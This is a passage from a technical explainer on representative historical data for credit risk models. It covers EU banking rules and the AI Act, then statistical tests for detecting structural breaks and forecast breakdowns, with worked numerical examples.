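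Many Dutch banks define bad years by percentiles, such as the worst fifth of years on some indicator. Pretorius warns that the choice of percentile can lead to complicated arguments. In his experience, the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, is "very strict" about this requirement because it directly affects capital.

When the EBA consulted on its draft, several banks asked what an appropriate mix was and what proportion of the history should be downturn years. The EBA replied that it could not define the terms in more detail, because business cycles differ between member states and default rates differ between types of loan. Banks would have to exercise judgement, and supervisors would assess it.

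This is a good reason not to set one figure for the whole of Europe, but a weaker reason to leave the method open. The EBA could have specified which indicators mark a bad year for each main type of loan, and the period over which to count bad years, while letting their share vary by country. Without such rules, two banks with identical mortgages can report default probabilities of 1.6% and 2.0% because they count bad years differently, which is the kind of difference the guidelines are meant to reduce.

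### Adjustment and margin

An adjustment aims at the most accurate estimate possible, so it can raise or lower the figure. The margin of conservatism comes on top and can only raise it. The bank has to quantify it in three categories and add them up:

estimate for capital = best estimate + A + B + C.

Category A covers defects in data and methods, including the need to adjust for an unrepresentative mix of years. Category B covers changes in lending standards, risk appetite, and the market or legal environment, along with other sources of uncertainty. Category C covers the general estimation error that remains even with perfect records, and its margin must be greater than zero. The EBA does not prescribe a formula for any category, though it mentions a 90% confidence interval as one possible method.

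In Example D, suppose the bank considers one bad year in three most likely but can't rule out two in five. The higher share would give an average of 2.2%, so the bank sets A at 0.2 percentage points. Nothing relevant has changed in the market or the bank's lending, so B is zero. For C, suppose the bank had 5,000 borrowers each year and they defaulted independently. The upper end of a 90% confidence interval is then about 0.12 points above the estimate. The figure for capital is 2.0% + 0.2% + 0.12% = 2.32%, compared with 1.6% in the raw data.

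Doubling the number of borrowers would reduce C to about 0.09 points but leave A unchanged, because the bank cannot learn how often bad years occur from the size of its loan book. C also looks small because its calculation treats defaults as independent. In a recession borrowers default together, so ten years of data contain much less information than 50,000 independent yearly records would.

During the consultation, some banks objected that several margins would count the same uncertainty twice and bring back the differences between banks that the guidelines were supposed to remove. Others expected supervisors to resist lowering a margin once it was in place. In response, the EBA reduced its four categories to three and let banks group related defects. It also stated that a bank may reduce its margin after repairing the underlying defect, and must keep excessive adjustments from distorting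 its capital requirements.

The EBA kept the simple sum. If the errors behind A and C in Example D were independent, a statistician would normally combine them as √(0.2² + 0.12²), or about 0.23 points, instead of 0.32. The EBA argues that they are not independent, because an adjustment for a data defect can affect the general estimation error. That justifies some caution, but adding the margins in full is right only if both errors always reach their worst values together. The banks' complaint about excess capital therefore has some merit, although in this example the two methods differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

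### A bad patch or a new regime

The rule on good and bad years assumes that the economy alternates between good and bad periods and that the share of bad years is fairly stable. A lasting break removes the basis for that assumption.

Suppose the two bad years in Example D are the two most recent. The best estimate is still 2.0% if they are the low point of an ordinary cycle, but it is 4% if they are the start of a new regime in which 4% is normal, because the eight good years then describe conditions that will not return. The bank can't tell which is true from ten yearly figures. The guidelines oblige it to consider the possibility of a new regime, because category B includes changes to the market environment and expected changes that the data do not yet show. But they contain no test for distinguishing a new regime from the low point of a cycle.

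The only numerical check in this part of the guidelines applies when a bank adjusts its average downwards. The bank must then compare the result with the mean of the last five years or the mean of all years, whichever is higher, and justify any figure below it. Suppose a bank lowers its estimate from the raw mean of 1.6% to 1.3% because it argues that only one year in ten is typically bad. The last five years average 2.2%, so it has to explain a gap of 0.9 percentage points. If it keeps the raw mean, it doesn't have to make this comparison, even though 1.6% is also below the five-year mean.

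Some banks warned that this benchmark would cause difficulties if the history contained structural breaks, but the EBA kept it to stop banks from treating a recent rise in defaults as a one-off. That is sensible when a break has made lending riskier, but after a break that made lending safer, the benchmark makes the more accurate estimate harder to justify. For example, if a reform permanently cut the default rate from 4% to 1% five years ago, and the bank has five years of data from each regime, the benchmark is 2.5%. The bank can use 1% only if it convinces its supervisor that the reform, and not a long run of luck, explains the fall.

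### Plans to simplify the rules

In February 2026 the EBA published a discussion paper, *Simplification and assessment of the credit risk framework*, with preliminary proposals for simplifying these requirements. It suggests that estimates of default probabilities and loss rates also follow the approach to representativeness in draft guidelines on conversion factors, which estimate how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw before defaulting.

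The draft would give banks more freedom in choosing data to develop a model, but the data used to test it would still have to be representative, because otherwise the test results may be biased. After a break, a bank could then build its ranking model largely on old records if it tested the model on new ones. This is sensible because a ranking often remains accurate when the overall level of defaults changes, and a test on recent borrowers would show whether it had. The bank would still need enough recent defaults to run the test.

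Under the proposal, a bank with unrepresentative calibration data would still have to keep the data, adjust the estimate and add a margin. The paper also does not define a representative mix. It mentions that default probabilities would need separate amendments, for example on the likely range of yearly default rates, and that the EBA is looking at calibration samples shorter than the history behind the long-run average.

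The EBA now accepts part of the banks' criticism of the margin of conservatism. It acknowledges that the work required for categories A and B may be out of proportion to the risk, and that methods for category C vary so much that results are hard to compare. It is considering an optional simpler method for A and B and more standardisation for C. The consultation closed on 10 May 2026, and the paper does not change the 2017 guidelines.

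### The looser American approach

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter of 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk for US banks. Two other federal bank regulators issued the new text jointly with the Federal Reserve. They also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not require data to be representative. It recommends critically assessing data quality and relevance, testing on data from a different period, and monitoring for changes in clients, markets or the relevance of the data. If a model stops performing as expected, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The text is mainly for banks with more than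 $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative or agentic AI. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

### Capital models and the AI Act

A European bank may have to meet both the capital rules and the AI Act, depending on what it uses a model for. Recital 58, which keeps capital models out of the high-risk class, says credit scorers are in it because they determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. It gives no reason for excluding capital models, but a likely one is that they are used to calculate how much capital a bank holds against a loan, rather than to help decide whether a particular person gets it. Models for lending to companies also fall outside the high-risk category for credit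 scoring, because it covers only natural persons.

The exclusion for capital models may not hold, because it appears in a recital, while the list of high-risk uses in Annex III makes an exception only for detecting financial fraud. Banks also seldom keep capital calculations fully separate from lending decisions. Under the "use test" in the capital rules, a bank must also use its internal ratings to manage risk and approve loans, so that it doesn't keep separate estimates for the supervisor and for its business. The ECB (2026) notes in its guide to internal models that the AI Act could affect capital models in this way. If a bank uses the same model to decide on loan applications from individuals, it is safest to assume that the Act's high-risk rules apply to that use.

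In November 2025 the EBA published the results of a mapping of the AI Act against EU banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions, but expected that banks might need to do some work to combine the two sets of rules. For historical data, that work mainly concerns the difference between the default rate in an average year and the rate in the years just ahead. Suppose the bank in Example D uses one model to calculate capital requirements and to assess loan applications. If a structural break has made 4% the normal default rate, the ten-year average of 2.0% is too low for both purposes. If the two bad years were only a recession that has ended, 2.0% is a sound basis for capital, but it overstates the risk of people who apply for a loan in the next good year. The bank can use the same ranking of borrowers for both purposes, but it has to justify the level of risk separately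 for each.

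## Testing past data for a structural break

Neither the AI Act nor the EBA's guidelines prescribe a test for structural breaks, so providers and banks have to choose their own. Econometricians have published such tests since 1960. The basic idea is to fit one model to the whole history and separate models to parts of it, then check whether the separate models fit better by more than chance would explain. These tests apply to records a lender already holds, and checking a model's errors once it is in use is a different task.

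### A break at a known date

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out how to test whether additional observations belong to the same regression as earlier ones. The analyst fits one model to all *n* records and adds up its squared errors, *S*<sub>all</sub>. The analyst then splits the records at the suspected date, fits the model to each part and adds up the squared errors of both, *S*<sub>split</sub>. This sum can't be larger than *S*<sub>all</sub>, because two sets of coefficients always fit at least as well as one. The test statistic is

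*F* = [(*S*<sub>all</sub> − *S*<sub>split</sub>) / *k*] / [*S*<sub>split</sub> / (*n* − *m*)],

where *k* is the number of coefficients that may change and *m* is the number of coefficients in the split model. The numerator is the improvement in fit per additional coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. If *k* is 1 and nothing has changed, *F* exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples, so 3.84 is the usual threshold.

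In Example A, a lender has 80 monthly loss rates from one regime and 20 from the next. Suppose it knows when the change happened. Only the mean can change, so *k* = 1 and *m* = 2. *F* is then the square of a z-value, which is the difference between the two means divided by its standard error of 0.25. A break size of 0.5 gives an expected z of 2. The actual z varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1, so it exceeds 1.96 (the square root of 3.84) only about half the time. The test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real break, is therefore about one half.

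| Break size | Loss rate before and after | Expected z | Power with 20 new months | New months needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% and 1.05% | 1 | 17% | No number is enough |
| 0.5 | 1% and 1.1% | 2 | 52% | 52 |
| 1 | 1% and 1.2% | 4 | 98% | 9 |

For the smallest break, power could not rise above 61% even with unlimited new data, because the average of the 80 old months would still be uncertain.

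The date has to come from outside the data, such as the date of a lockdown or a new insolvency law. A lender that picks the month in which losses jump on a chart has already searched the data, so 3.84 is too low a threshold. The formula also assumes that the noise is equally large before and after the date. Hansen (2012) therefore prefers a version called the Wald test in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, because it can estimate the noise separately for each period.

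### What "no break found" is worth

A provider might write in its documentation that it tested its data at the 5% level and found no break. In Example A, a lender whose loss rate had risen from 1% to 1.1% could truthfully write this 48% of the time. With five new months instead of 20, it could do so 81% of the time, because the test is less likely to detect a break when there is less data from the new regime.

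A finding of no break is therefore weak evidence that none occurred, unless the provider also reports the test's power. In Example A, the provider could report that the test had a 98% chance of detecting a rise to 1.2% but only a 52% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1%. Whether that is good enough depends on how large an error is acceptable for the system's intended purpose.

A confidence interval is even more useful. Suppose the last 20 months average 0.3 standard deviations above the first 80. The z-value is 1.2, so the test finds no break. But the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.19 to 0.79 standard deviations, or from a fall of 0.04 percentage points to a rise of 0.16. The data are therefore compatible with a loss rate of almost 1.16%. A supervisor has good reason to ask for such an interval before accepting a clean result.

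### Searching for the date

Often nobody knows when a break happened, or whether one did. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 to calculate the statistic for every possible date and use the largest value. But the largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed. Andrews worked out how high for a wide class of models in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (1993).

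The threshold depends on how many coefficients may change and on how much of the history the search leaves out at each end. Hansen recommends leaving out 15% at each end. With that setting, the 5% threshold for one coefficient is 8.68 in the corrected table that Andrews published in 2003, more than twice the 3.84 for a known date. The threshold rises to 9.71 if the search leaves out only 5% at each end, and to 11.72 if it leaves out 15% but two coefficients may change. The original table had a serious error only for eight coefficients, where the thresholds were so low that a nominal 5% test gave a false alarm 8.4% of the time.

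Stock (2004), in *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle*, explains that searching for the break date gives the analyst "multiple opportunities to reject" stability, so the test at each date has to meet a stricter standard. The z-value has to exceed 2.95 instead of 1.96. In Example A, the chance of exceeding 2.95 at the true date is 17% for a break size of 0.5 and 85% for a break size of 1, compared with 52% and 98% when the lender knew the date. The full search detects the break somewhat more often than this, because the z-value may exceed 2.95 at a neighbouring date even when it doesn't at the true date.

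The best estimate of the date is the one that leaves the smallest sum of squared errors. Hansen's slides also give a formula by Jushan Bai for a confidence interval around it. For a change in the mean with independent noise, the 95% interval extends about

11 / (break size)²

months to either side. That is 11 months for a break size of 1 and 44 months for a break size of 0.5. For 0.25 it is 176 months, which is longer than the lender's whole history. Collecting older records would not narrow the interval, because only the months around the break help to locate it. So a lender may know that its data contain a break and still be unable to sort its records into old and new.

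Even these intervals are too narrow when the break is small, as Casini and Perron point out. An alternative interval by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller contains the true date about as often as it should, but it can cover the entire history. Hansen applied both methods to a model of US GDP growth from 1960 to 2011 and estimated a break in the last quarter of 1980. Bai's 90% interval ran from 1979 to 1982. Elliott and Müller's ran from the second quarter of 1981 to 2011, so it didn't include the estimated date.

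There may have been no break in this model. The largest statistic was 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72, which gave a p-value of 0.008. But that threshold is accurate only in large samples. Hansen then kept the actual inputs, simulated outcomes without a break and counted how often the largest statistic reached the observed value. This raised the p-value to 0.106. Lenders with short histories should run this kind of simulation, although Hansen's version works only if the errors are not correlated over time.

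### Several breaks

A search for one break can miss a change that later reverses. Suppose a lender's loss rate rises by one standard deviation in months 41 to 60 of 100 and then returns to its old level. Comparing the average loss rate before and after any single split gives an expected z of at most about 1.6, because at least one side mixes high months with normal ones. Comparing the 20 high months with the other 80 would give an expected z of 4.

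Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for finding several breaks. For a given number of breaks, it picks the dates that minimise the total squared errors across all regimes. Trying every combination of dates would take too long, since there are about 72 million ways to place five breaks in 100 months. But those combinations use at most 5,050 different stretches of consecutive months, so the algorithm calculates the squared errors for each stretch once and then finds the combination with the smallest total. If the breaks are far enough apart, the lender can calculate the interval for each date as it would for a single break.

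To find the number of breaks, Casini and Perron recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a maximum, and they consider a maximum of five enough for most purposes. If this test rejects stability, the analyst checks whether adding one more break significantly improves the fit, and repeats this until it does not. Starting with a test for a single break can end the process too early, as with the temporary rise. Forecasters mostly need to find the last break, so Hansen suggests testing the full history, splitting it at the break if there is one, and testing the later part again.

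### An indicator for every date

Indicator saturation starts from the opposite end, with a possible break at almost every date. The analyst adds a variable for each date *s* that is 0 before that date and 1 from then on,

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub>′β + Σ<sub>s</sub> γ<sub>s</sub> · 1(*t* ≥ *s*) + ε<sub>t</sub>,

where γ<sub>s</sub> is the size of the jump at date *s*. This produces nearly as many coefficients as records, too many for an ordinary regression to estimate well. The established procedure therefore tests the indicators in blocks and keeps the significant ones. The approach suits a lender with several regions or products, each of which may change at a different time.

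*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) presents a method that calculates a probability for each possible break. By default, the method gives each one a 50% chance before seeing the data. It also assumes that a break is unlikely to be tiny, which keeps out many spurious ones. It reports any date at which the data raise the probability of a break above 50%. Indicators for neighbouring dates are almost identical, so the evidence for a break is often spread over several of them. The method can therefore also report a window of two or three periods, with thresholds of 67% and 83%.

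Konrad and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with the block procedure on simulated data for ten units over 30 periods, with break sizes from 0.5 to 10. When four units had one break each, the two methods did about equally well. When eight units had breaks, and four of those had two, the block procedure became much less accurate, even for break sizes above 3, while the Bayesian method remained accurate.

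A provider could use these probabilities to document a 30% chance of a break, which is more informative than "not significant". But the starting assumptions need attention. In the simulations, the assumed chance of a jump being smaller than one standard deviation was only 1%. None of the breaks in Example A is larger than that, so a lender using this setting would start by assuming that the breaks it is looking for are very unlikely.

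### Where the tests go wrong

The most recent break matters most for representativeness, but it is the hardest to find. A search that leaves out the last 15% of a 100-month history can't find a break in the last 15 months. One month after a break of size 1, even a lender that knows the date of the break has only about a 17% chance of detecting it.

Hansen describes another test by Andrews, for a break in the last few observations. It compares the model's errors in those observations with its errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. If very few earlier stretches look as unusual, the test rejects stability. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* says that such tests are not consistent. Their power doesn't approach 100% as the history gets longer, so the lender has to wait for more new data.

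Outliers can look like breaks. If one month's loss rate is ten standard deviations above normal, perhaps because of a single large fraud, it raises the average of 20 months by as much as a break of 0.5 standard deviations. In the last month, a break and an outlier are mathematically identical. Analysts can add an indicator for the odd month or, like Konrad and colleagues, give suspected outliers less weight. But if they do this too readily, they may remove the first months of a real break.

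Serial correlation causes more trouble for loan data, because bad months usually follow bad months. Suppose the noise in Example A has a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next. The standard error of the difference in means is then about 0.42. A lender that still uses 0.25 will get a false alarm about 24% of the time instead of 5%. If it uses 0.42, the test's power to detect the three break sizes falls from 17%, 52% and 98% to 9%, 22% and 66%.

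Statistical packages offer versions of these tests that allow for serial correlation, but Casini and Perron warn that these versions can still give too many false alarms when the correlation is strong. They also advise against the Lagrange multiplier (LM) version, which estimates the noise from a model without a break. A large break inflates that estimate, so the test's power can fall towards zero as the break gets larger.

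Andrews's thresholds assume that the distribution of the inputs is stable. Hansen showed that a break in the inputs can distort the test, so a lender who gets a significant result may mistake covariate shift for concept shift. The simulation that Hansen used for GDP corrects this distortion as well. A test on the coefficients can also miss a change in the noise. In Hansen's GDP model, the evidence for a break in the coefficients was weak, but the variance of the errors clearly fell in about 1983, from 14.8 to 4.9.

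Finally, a credit scorer may have dozens of inputs. If a lender tests 40 stable and independent inputs at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms and has an 87% chance of at least one. It can prevent most false alarms by testing each input at 5%/40 = 0.125%. But with the data of Example A, this reduces the power to find a break of size 0.5 in a given input from 52% to 11%.

### How common breaks are

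Stock and Watson (1996), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, looked for breaks in 76 monthly US economic series. They chose the series by judgement because a random draw from a database would have included too many of some kinds, such as interest rates. They tested each series on its own and in 5,700 pairs, in which past values of one series help to forecast the other.

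The working paper by Stock and Watson (1994) covers 1959 to 1993. The search for a single break rejected stability for 50% of the individual series at the 5% level and for about 60% of the pairs at the 10% level. If every relation had been stable, those shares should have been about 5% and 10%. The test rejected stability for all the interest rate and inflation series, but not for business failures or government finances. Stock and Watson used large-sample thresholds and expected the approximation to explain only a small fraction of the rejections. Hansen's GDP example, where the evidence for a break weakened after a simulation, suggests a little more caution, especially for the pairs, which involve 13 coefficients each.

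In *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, Boot and Pick (2019) applied the same kind of search to 130 monthly US series, with data up to 2015. They used ten-year windows and tested only for a change in the intercept, which sets a series' average level. The search found a break in 21.9% of the windows when the model used one past month, and in 11.4% when it used six. Lower figures are to be expected because ten years contain fewer breaks than 35 and give the test less data.

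Boot and Pick then tested how often the break was large enough for a forecast based only on later data to beat one based on the whole window. They found such breaks in 10.2% and 3.7% of the windows. By contrast, Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) found breaks in the vast majority of 60 quarterly and monthly series, and found them important for forecasting.

None of these studies gives a rate that a lender could apply to its own loans. But they make it hard to defend treating stability as the default and waiting for a test to disprove it. Suppose the lender in Example A thinks there is a 50% chance that a break of size 0.5 happened at the known date, and the test finds nothing. The probability of a break is then

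(0.5 × 0.48) / (0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 34%.

The same calculation gives a probability of about 2% for a break of size 1, so the lender can practically rule it out. For a break of size 0.25, the probability falls only from 50% to 47%.

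## Noticing a break after the model is in use

Once a model is in use, its owner can compare each forecast with what happened. A forecast breakdown means that the errors in use are significantly larger than the errors on the fitting data. It isn't the same as a structural break. Rossi (2022), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, points out that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. For example, errors grow when the noise grows, even if every coefficient stays the same.

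### The surprise loss

Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, developed the best-known test for a forecast breakdown. It works as follows:

1. Choose a loss, which is a measure of how bad an error is. The usual choice is the squared error.
2. Calculate the average loss on the *m* observations in the fitting data.
3. Subtract this average from the loss on each of the *n* observations since the model went into use. Each difference is a surprise loss.
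4. Average the surprise losses and compare the result with zero.

The test statistic is

*t* = √*n* · (mean surprise loss) / σ̂,

where σ̂ is an estimate of the standard deviation of √*n* times the mean surprise loss. If the model forecasts as well as its past fit suggested, *t* is close to zero. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because most users don't mind errors that are smaller than expected.

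The average loss on the fitting data is uncertain, so σ̂ has to allow for that. The working paper, Giacomini and Rossi (2005), gives simple corrections that apply when the same loss is used for fitting and evaluation and the losses have a stable variance. If the owner fits the model only once, the variance of the losses has to be multiplied by 1 + *n*/*m*, which doubles it once the model has been in use for as many months as the fitting data cover. If the owner refits the model every month on all the data so far, the factor is 1.

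Overfitting can look like a breakdown, because a model's expected error in use exceeds its average error on the fitting data even if nothing has changed. For a linear model with *k* coefficients fitted to *m* observations, the gap in squared error is about 2*k*/*m* times the noise variance. With ten coefficients and 80 months of data, that is a quarter of the noise variance. Giacomini and Rossi therefore subtract an estimate of this effect. In one of their simulations, with a rolling window of 50 observations and 150 forecasts, the test gave a false alarm 49% of the time without the correction and 7% with it, compared with an intended rate of 5%.

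Unlike many structural break tests, the forecast breakdown test remains reliable when only the inputs change. Giacomini and Rossi simulated inflation from actual US unemployment figures, keeping the coefficients constant. A structural break test by Elliott and Müller wrongly found instability every time, because the unemployment series was unstable. With 150 observations before the start of forecasting and 150 after, the forecast breakdown test gave a false alarm in only 7% to 8% of cases.

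### Forecasts of US inflation

Giacomini and Rossi applied the test to the Phillips curve, a model that forecasts changes in US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. They first used the data available to forecasters at the time, with a rolling window of 60 quarters and forecasts starting in 1993. For forecasts one year ahead, the p-value was 0.002 or lower in all five versions of the model. For forecasts three months ahead, four of the five p-values were between 0.45 and 0.87.

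With revised monthly data from 1948 to 2004 and a window of 241 months, by contrast, the p-values were between 0.004 and 0.039 for forecasts one month ahead, but at least 0.11 for forecasts a year ahead. So the same model can break down at one horizon and not at another, and the test result can depend on whether the data include later revisions. A lender that forecasts default within 12 months should therefore test its forecasts at that horizon, using the records it had when it made them.

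The method can also help predict breakdowns by regressing past surprise losses on economic indicators. In the revised data, inflation volatility helped explain the surprise losses for forecasts a year ahead. A lender could try the same with unemployment or interest rates.

A breakdown is not always a reason to replace the model. Casini and Perron note that forecast losses can change because the variance of the shocks has changed, in which case the forecasts may still be the best available. But a bank that also reports how uncertain its estimates are, for instance through a margin of conservatism, would then have to revise its measure of that uncertainty.

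### Squared errors and average errors

A breakdown test on squared errors can be very slow to notice a change in level. Suppose the lender in Example A has a fixed model that forecasts the old loss rate, and the loss rate rises by 0.5 standard deviations on the day the model goes into use. The errors used to average 0, with a variance of 1. Now they average 0.5, so the expected squared error rises from 1 to

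1 + 0.5² = 1.25.

If the noise is normal, the variance of the squared error is now 2 + 4 × 0.5² = 3. The expected t-value after *n* months is therefore √*n* × 0.25/√3, which reaches 1.645 only after about 130 months, or nearly 11 years. If the lender tests the average error instead, the expected t-value is √*n* × 0.5, which reaches 1.645 after about 11 months.

| Break size | Expected squared error after the break | Months until expected t is 1.645, squared error | Months until expected t is 1.645, average error |
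|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1,560 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 130 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 3 |

Even after these waiting times, the test detects the break only about half the time. The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent from month to month and that the lender knew the old level exactly. If the lender had to estimate the old level from 80 months of data, the test on the average error would take 13 months instead of 11. The expected t-value for the squared error could not rise above about 1.3, however long the lender waited, so it would never reach 1.645.

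The test on squared errors is slower because squaring makes a small shift even smaller. Giacomini and Rossi show that when the same loss is used to fit and evaluate a model, a forecast breakdown requires larger parameter changes than those structural break tests are designed to detect. They also note that using the error itself as the loss turns their test into a test for biased forecasts, which is the faster test in the table.

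The average error also misses some breaks. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 1.25 and the level stays the same, the average error remains zero. Errors in different groups can also cancel out. Suppose that in Example B the default rate of the self-employed rises from 6% to 10% while that of employees falls from 2% to 1%. The overall default rate is still 2.8%, so a lender that tracks only the overall average error would miss the change. It should track the average error for each important group as well as the squared error.

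### Breaks that come later or do not last

In the cases so far, the break came on the first day of use. *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance* (Perron and Yamamoto, 2018) shows that, for a model fitted once, the square of Giacomini and Rossi's statistic is equivalent to an ordinary test for a change in the average loss at a known date, the boundary between the fitting data and the later data. The test loses power if the break comes at any other time.

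Suppose the model works well for 40 months before a break of 0.5 standard deviations. The good months dilute the bad ones, so the expected t-value for the average error reaches 1.645 only 27 months after the break, instead of the 11 months it would take if the average started at the break.

Refitting the model also makes a break harder to detect, because records from the new regime enter the fitting data and raise the average loss on it. Perron and Yamamoto therefore recommend testing with a model fitted once, although they accept that regular refitting usually gives better forecasts. A lender can do both by keeping a frozen copy of the original model for monitoring and using the updated one for decisions.

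In some settings the test's power falls as the break gets larger. This can happen when a model forecasts each month's value from the previous month's and the break falls inside the data used to fit it. The break pushes the coefficient on the previous month's value towards one, so the model forecasts little change from month to month. A lasting change in level then produces one large error followed by normal ones, which affects the test in the same way as an outlier.

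Another cause is the correction for serial correlation. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, show that a break makes losses in different months look more strongly correlated than they are. This inflates the estimated variance and lowers the t-value. Suppose a lender's squared errors average 1 over the first 50 months and 2 over the next 50. The difference adds about 0.25 to the variance and to the covariance at every short lag. With a standard correction that covers ten lags, the variance estimate rises from about 4 to 6.75, which reduces the t-value by almost a quarter. Including more lags reduces it further.

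Perron and Yamamoto propose two tests that search for the date of the change. The double sup-Wald test tries many boundaries between the fitting data and the later data, and for each one checks the later losses for a change. The total loss UDmax test checks the whole series of losses for up to five changes. In one simulation, the noise increased in the middle third of 150 periods and then returned to normal. With the boundary after period 40, Giacomini and Rossi's test detected even the largest increase only 30% of the time, compared with about 99% for both new tests.

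Perron and Yamamoto also returned to US inflation, using monthly data from 1959 to 2004 and modelling the level of inflation instead of its change. When the model included past inflation, both new tests found a change, but neither Giacomini and Rossi's test nor a version of it that searches over boundaries did. Inflation was high around 1980 and calmer afterwards, so the new tests' results are more believable here. However, the new tests can give too many false alarms in short samples. With 150 periods, a model that included the previous value, and a correction for serial correlation, the total loss test gave a false alarm 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

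Casini's *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure under a Continuous Record Asymptotic* (2018) concentrates on temporary failures. A model might forecast badly from 2007 to 2012 and well afterwards. A test that averages over the whole period of use can miss this, although anyone relying on the model in 2009 would have wanted to know. Casini divides the period of use into blocks and looks for the largest jump in average surprise loss from one block to the next. In his simulations, this raised power by about 30% to 40% when the failure was short or came late in the sample. Giacomini and Rossi's test was slightly better for failures that lasted more than half of a long period of use. The block test is sensitive to the number of blocks, and too many can cause false alarms.

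A lender looking for a lasting break therefore doesn't necessarily need Casini's test. But in the first months after a break, nobody knows whether it will last, so a test that reacts to short failures is more useful during that period.

### Testing every month

All these tests assume that the lender looks at the data once. In practice it will probably look every month, and each look is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose nothing has changed and the lender tests the average error each month on all the data so far, with the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. The chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after the first test, 19% after ten, 32% after 50 and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as the testing continues.

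The econometricians Chia-Shang Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White addressed this problem in 1996 with sequential monitoring. The lender adds up the errors since the start of use and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a boundary. The boundary widens over time, in such a way that the chance of *ever* crossing it without a break stays at 5%. If *S*<sub>n</sub> is the sum of the first *n* errors in standard deviations, one boundary with this property is

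|*S*<sub>n</sub>| > √[(*n* + 10) · (5.99 + ln(1 + *n*/10))].

After a break of size 0.5 on the first day of use, the expected sum crosses this boundary after about 39 months. A single two-sided test would need about 15, but only if the lender had decided in advance to test once, in that month. The extra two years are the price of being able to look every month. (The number 10 is a choice, and other values make the boundary more sensitive to earlier or later breaks.)

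If the break comes later, the sum still contains all the good months before it, and the boundary has widened in the meantime. Drift detectors for streaming data avoid this by forgetting uneventful periods. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. A version that detects increases needs only one stored number, *C*, which starts at zero. Each month the lender calculates

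*C*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>t−1</sub> + *e*<sub>t</sub> − *a*),

where *e*<sub>t</sub> is the actual loss rate minus the forecast, in standard deviations. The allowance *a* is usually half the break size that the lender wants to detect. If *C* exceeds a limit *h*, the detector raises an alarm.

With an allowance of 0.25, monthly errors of 0.6, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.9 take *C* to 0.35, 1.20, 0.55 and 1.20. While the model works, *C* keeps returning to zero but never goes below it, so good months cannot offset later bad ones. After a break of size 0.5, *C* rises by an average of 0.25 a month.

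If *C* is at zero when the break comes and the limit is 5, the detector takes about 17 months on average to detect a break of size 0.5. It takes about 38 months for a break of size 0.25 and 7 for a break of size 1. Without a break, it gives a false alarm about once every 12 years on average, so the chance of one within five years is roughly a third. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof of a break. These figures assume independent errors, and if the correlation from one month to the next is 0.5, false alarms come several times as often unless the lender raises the limit.

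The right limit depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed break would do. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that common procedures put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they have little power to find breakdowns in small samples. They wrote for central banks such as the Bank of England, where a missed break can lead to harmful policy, and they set the test's significance level with that in mind.

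The same reasoning applies to lenders. After 11 months, a one-sided test of the average error at the 5% level has about a 50% chance of detecting a break of size 0.5. At the 20% level, the chance is 79%. If an alarm only means that two analysts spend a week checking the data, the 20% level may well be the better choice.

### Watching the inputs

Errors are only known once outcomes are known, but a lender sees its applicants' data at once. Many lenders therefore monitor inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides an input, or the model's score, into bands and calculates

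PSI = Σ<sub>i</sub> (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) · ln(*q*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>),

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the training data in band *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the share of recent applicants. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and a value above 0.25 as a major change.

In Example B, the self-employed share of loans rises from 20% to 50% when the mix changes. The index is

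(0.5 − 0.2) · ln(0.5/0.2) + (0.5 − 0.8) · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.42,

well above the alarm level. When the self-employed start to default more often, the mix stays the same and the index is exactly 0. The index therefore raises an alarm for the change that left the model's estimates for individual borrowers correct, and misses the one that made them wrong. A low index says nothing about concept shift, so a provider shouldn't present it as evidence that the model still works.

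The customary thresholds also do not depend on the number of applicants. With ten equally common bands and only 50 applicants a month, the index exceeds 0.25 by chance in roughly one month in five. With 10,000 applicants, a rise in the self-employed share from 20% to 25% is very unlikely to be due to chance, yet the index is only 0.014. The share would have to reach about 43% for the index to exceed 0.25.

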